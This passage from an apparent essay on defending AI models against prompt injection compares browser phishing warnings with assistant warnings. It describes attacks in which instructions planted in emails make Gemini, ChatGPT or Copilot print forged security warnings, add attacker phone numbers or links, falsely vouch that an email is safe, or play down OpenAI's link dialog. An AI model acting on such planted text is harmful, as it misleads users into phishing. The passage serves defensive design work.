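When a browser detects an attack with certainty, it shows an error page that the user can't bypass. In Akhawe and Felt's data, 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings were of this kind, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Gemini also blocks content without giving the user a choice, but Google doesn't publish the confidence threshold for its classifiers. Blocking still seems reasonable for summaries, because the email remains in the inbox. If users could choose to include a suspicious email anyway, they would have to judge an instruction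 that might be invisible.

OpenAI could also block some links instead of asking the user, for example when ChatGPT has added the user's email address to a link from an unrelated web page. This rule would need exceptions, such as for unsubscribe links copied unchanged from an email. These often contain the recipient's address, but the sender already knew it.

### When the attacker writes the warning

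In the demonstrations against Gmail, ChatGPT and Copilot, the deceptive answer was a security warning. The Copilot version matched some of the advice from research on warnings. It had a prominent heading, described a specific threat and offered one clear action, clicking the attacker's link. Techniques that make genuine warnings more persuasive can also make forged ones more persuasive.

An attacker could also imitate Gemini's own notices, because their wording is public and neither contains anything that only Google could know. A planted instruction could make the model print the same notice with a phone number added, or falsely state that Google had checked the email and found it safe.

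Browsers limit this problem by reserving part of the screen. A web page can draw anything inside its own area, including a convincing copy of a browser warning, but it can't normally change the address displayed above it. The browser's full-page warnings appear in the page's area, but they replace the page, so the attacker's text isn't beside them.

A reserved area only helps people who look at it. In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) asked 22 people to judge whether 20 websites were fraudulent. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, but 23% of them didn't look at the address bar or the browser's other security indicators. Across all participants, 40% of the choices were wrong.

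Researchers have also tried to give genuine windows a mark that attackers can't copy. Egelman and colleagues describe one design in which the user chooses a personal image for a trusted window, and another in which the borders of genuine windows blink at the same random rate. Bank of America used a simpler system, SiteKey, which showed customers a previously chosen image before they typed their password. In a test of SiteKey, 92% of participants logged in even though their image was missing, which suggests that people easily overlook a missing sign of safety. The sample may have been biased, however, because people with privacy or security concerns had refused to take part.

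An assistant could show genuine warnings above the answer, in a strip that only the application can write to. The renderer would keep the model's text inside the answer area and prevent it from using the strip's colours and icons. The strip should stay in the same place even if its appearance changes to reduce habituation. Otherwise, users who are used to warnings that look different each time may accept a forged one as another version.

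The provider of an assistant can also edit the untrusted area, which a browser normally can't do. If genuine account alerts always appear in the strip, an output filter can remove any sentence in the answer that is worded as an alert from the provider. The assistant would still need to summarize a real email about a new sign-in, but it could write "An email from this address reports a new sign-in" instead of repeating the alert as its own. The filter would miss some rewordings, so the strip would still be needed.

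The warning strip has to be separate from the content, as external-sender banners in email show. If a mail system inserts its banner into the body of the email, the sender may be able to hide it with styling or add a fake banner marking the message as verified. A label that the mail program draws outside the message avoids both problems.

OpenAI's dialog is harder to forge convincingly than a line of text, because the application displays it separately when the user tries to open a link. But a planted instruction can still make the assistant dismiss the dialog in its answer, for example by calling it a routine step. In the study by Egelman and colleagues, some participants ignored genuine browser warnings because they trusted the brand in the email or because it arrived just after their purchase. A plausible answer from a trusted assistant could have the same effect.

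Voice assistants have no screen area to reserve. A distinctive sound before genuine warnings might serve the same purpose if the model can't produce that sound. Listeners would still have to notice when it was missing, which is the same difficulty SiteKey's users had.

### How far the browser findings apply

The findings on habituation are the most likely to apply to assistants, because they concern how people respond to repeated messages of any kind. Making the safe button more prominent should also help in a dialog such as OpenAI's. The exact percentages are much less transferable, since they come from old browsers and phones and from people doing different tasks.

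People probably heeded phishing warnings so often because the warnings were accurate. In the laboratory study, all but three of the people who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it. Malicious emails are so rare that most flags from an injection classifier could be false. If an assistant showed a prominent warning for every flag, users might therefore ignore the warnings as often as they ignored Chrome's SSL warnings, even if the design were much better.

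A browser shows its full-page warning before the user can read the site, but an assistant that displays its answer word by word may detect a false sentence only after the user has read it. Removing the sentence then may not stop the user from believing it. The application could finish its checks before showing the answer, but the user would have to wait.

Finally, warnings can make people too confident when no warning appears. Egelman and colleagues cite a study in which people who had read a help file about a browser's security indicators became less suspicious of fraudulent sites that triggered no warning. People who learn to expect Gemini's notices might likewise trust a deceptive summary more when it appears without one.
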